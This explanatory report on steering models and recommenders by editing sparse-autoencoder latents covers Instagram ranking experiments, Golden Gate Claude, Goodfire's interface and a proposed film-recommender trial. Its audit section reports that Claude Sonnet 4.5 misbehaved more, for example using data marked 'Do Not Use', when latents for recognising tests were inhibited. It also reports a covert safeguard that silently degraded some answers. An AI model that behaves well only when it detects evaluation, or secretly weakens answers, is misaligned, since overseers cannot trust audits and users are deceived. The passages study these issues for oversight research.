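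At launch, the term increased sessions (separate visits to the app) by 0.066%, and a repeat of the test confirmed the gain. The engineers kept adjusting the score's other weights, and eight weeks later a new experiment compared the score with and without the term. The term still increased time spent on the feed, as it was designed to, by 0.218%. But it no longer produced a detectable increase in sessions, where the difference was only 0.009%, with a margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points.

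Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to the retuning, though they did not test it separately from whatever else changed in those weeks. Luck at launch may explain some of the fall, because companies tend to launch changes whose first results look unusually good. By contrast, a related term in another part of the feed left sessions flat at launch but gave a small, significant gain in the later experiment.

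Offline measurements poorly predicted which terms would succeed. Terms based on viewers' habits of liking and commenting looked promising in recorded data but never produced a stable gain. A term based on sharing posts outside Instagram ranked ninth of ten by the same offline measure but clearly increased sharing and sessions. An operator could likewise use offline results to choose which latents to test, without assuming that the latent with the strongest offline effect will benefit users most.

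### Public demonstrations of steering

The best-known public edit of a language model's latent lasted one day in 2024. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers had increased the activation of the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It also responded to a request for a love story with one about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

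Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude demonstration showed that a company could serve an edited model to the public and that the edit's main effect matched the latent's label. Anthropic called the edit "precise" and "surgical", which describes the change to the activations better than the change in behaviour, since most replies began to mention the bridge whether or not it was relevant. The demonstration had no matched control, and it gives no evidence about ablation because Anthropic raised the latent's activation.

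*Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), from the interpretability company Goodfire, introduced a chat interface for Llama-3-8B that let people choose the edits themselves. The interface used an SAE at layer 19, with labels for the latents written by Claude, and it used gradients to suggest latents that had affected the reply. Users could set a latent anywhere between its highest observed value and the negative of that value. These edits left the SAE's reconstruction error in place.

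Some latents steered the model reliably, while others that looked very similar did little or nothing. Goodfire suggests that a concept may be spread over several layers, so an edit at one layer would miss part of it. The SAE also contained "echo" latents that were active on similar inputs. Raising one of them was usually enough to produce a behaviour, but preventing it often required setting several to negative values. This matches the pattern in the laboratory experiments, although Goodfire reports it as an observation without success rates.

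By February 2026, Goodfire had deprecated the interface and its API, which let developers use the system in their own software. Goodfire gave no reason in its notice, so the deprecation is not evidence that steering failed. A developer could have used the API to build a latent edit into an ordinary product, but Goodfire's account of the interface describes a research preview, not a lasting edit to a model in live use.

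### Edits in audits before release

Anthropic has also edited latents to find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. During the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, some latents became more active on "honeypot" prompts, which give the model an opportunity to misbehave. One was labelled "fake or suspicious content". The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an audit in which researchers inhibited latents of this kind while an automated auditor tested the model in invented scenarios. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes the method as steering along SAE latents, so it was not necessarily zero ablation.

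Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported that the edited model mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more in some settings. In one scenario, the unedited model refused to train a system on user data marked "Do Not Use". With the "fake or suspicious content" latent inhibited, the model used the data and acknowledged that this broke the rules. Single transcripts vary by chance, but Anthropic found a broad increase in unethical behaviour across the audits.

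Anthropic compared several edits with control settings and also checked whether the latents affect unedited behaviour. Researchers collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model to 100 honeypot prompts. Among responses that did not mention a test, the latents' natural activity predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance. The latents may therefore reduce misbehaviour in normal operation, but they explain only a small part of it.

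Misbehaviour may have increased because the edit removed information about being tested, or because the model no longer wrote that it was in a test. General damage to the model could also explain the increase, since steering along unrelated directions can weaken refusals. Even with the edits, the rate of concerning behaviour never exceeded that of Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. The edits were made only for the audit, and users received the model without them.

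Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes similar experiments. Researchers inhibited internal representations of being evaluated. They also steered against "grader awareness", which concerns how the model's work will be scored, and this changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding tasks. Such representations need not be SAE latents, so these experiments are weaker evidence about labelled latents than the Sonnet 4.5 audit. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

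Auditors can accept side effects that would be unacceptable in a public service, because no user relies on the edited output. But they still need matched controls, or they could mistake damage from the edit for previously hidden behaviour.

### Steering for ordinary users

The closest known case to a lasting edit to a live model came with the public release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping others build frontier language models, so when the system detected a request for such help, it would make the answer less useful without telling the user. The original system card, which Willison (2026) quotes, listed changing the prompt, steering vectors, and fine-tuning a small number of weights as possible methods.

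Anthropic estimated that the covert safeguard on Claude Fable 5 would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers objected strongly to the secrecy. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company apologised and decided to make the safeguard visible. According to Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the change came within 48 hours. In Anthropic's apps, a Claude Opus model then answered these requests, and the user saw a notice saying so.

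The case is not evidence that a labelled latent can control a live model, because steering was only one of the listed methods and a steering vector does not have to come from an SAE. It does show why disclosure matters. An edit to activations changes neither the weights nor the user's prompt, so the user has little chance of detecting it. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that companies should take guarantees about what happens while a model runs as seriously as their published specifications for its behaviour.

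### A trial that would settle the question for a recommender

A recommender is well suited to a decisive trial because the service can count the genres it shows. Suppose a film service offers a "less science fiction" setting, tells the people who choose it that it is testing several versions, and then randomly assigns them to four groups.

| Group | Change | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | None | Baseline |
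| Ablation | Set the science-fiction latent to zero | Measures the edit's effect |
| Matched controls | Set other latents of similar frequency and strength to zero | Shows what an arbitrary ablation does |
| Genre penalty | Lower the final scores of films tagged as science fiction | Shows whether the SAE improves on a simple rule |

All latent edits should keep the reconstruction error. A fifth group could receive a small negative clamp, because ablation alone may not remove all the science fiction.

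Before the trial, the engineers would fix the latent, the dose and the predicted result. For example, they might predict that science fiction will fall from 18% to 12% of the films shown, and count anything from 10% to 14% as a success. They would also set limits for side effects, such as changes in the balance among other genres, the variety of films shown, the time people spend watching other genres, and return visits. The whole confidence interval for each side effect should lie within its limit, because a change could fail to reach significance just because the trial had too few users.

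Choosing the measures in advance matters because a large service can track so many. Chen and colleagues' six experiments produced 270 results, and about 14 of them would have looked significant by chance alone. They therefore judged each term only on the measures that would have been their reason for launching it.

The service should record the candidates, the recommender's ranking and the final list, so that engineers can see where an effect disappears. It should also record the latent's starting value for every user. An average that includes users whose value is already zero would make the edit look weaker than it is for everyone else.

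Testing the label needs far fewer users than testing the benefit. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

users, where $s$ is the standard deviation between users. If science fiction's share varies between users by 20 percentage points, about 1,600 users per group are enough to detect a fall of 2 points. If the standard deviation of visits equals their average, detecting a 0.1% change takes about 15.7 million users per group, nearly twice as many as in Recombee's trial. A smaller service could therefore test whether the latent does what its label predicts, but might have to ask people directly whether they prefer the new lists.

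If the groups shared training data during the trial, choices that people made from edited lists would change the recommender for everyone, including the unedited group. To prevent this, the service could train a separate copy for each group or leave the trial's data out of training until the first measurement is complete.

The service would then retrain the recommender and repeat the trial with the same predictions. Some users would get the edit from the old SAE, and others would get one from a new SAE, with the latent chosen by a rule fixed before the first trial, such as the strongest correlation with the genre. If only the new SAE worked, the service would know that control requires a new SAE after each retraining. If neither worked, the first success would have depended on one version of the recommender. Measuring again after eight weeks of ordinary retuning would show whether the benefit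 to users had faded, as it did on Instagram, even if the edit still reduced science fiction recommendations.
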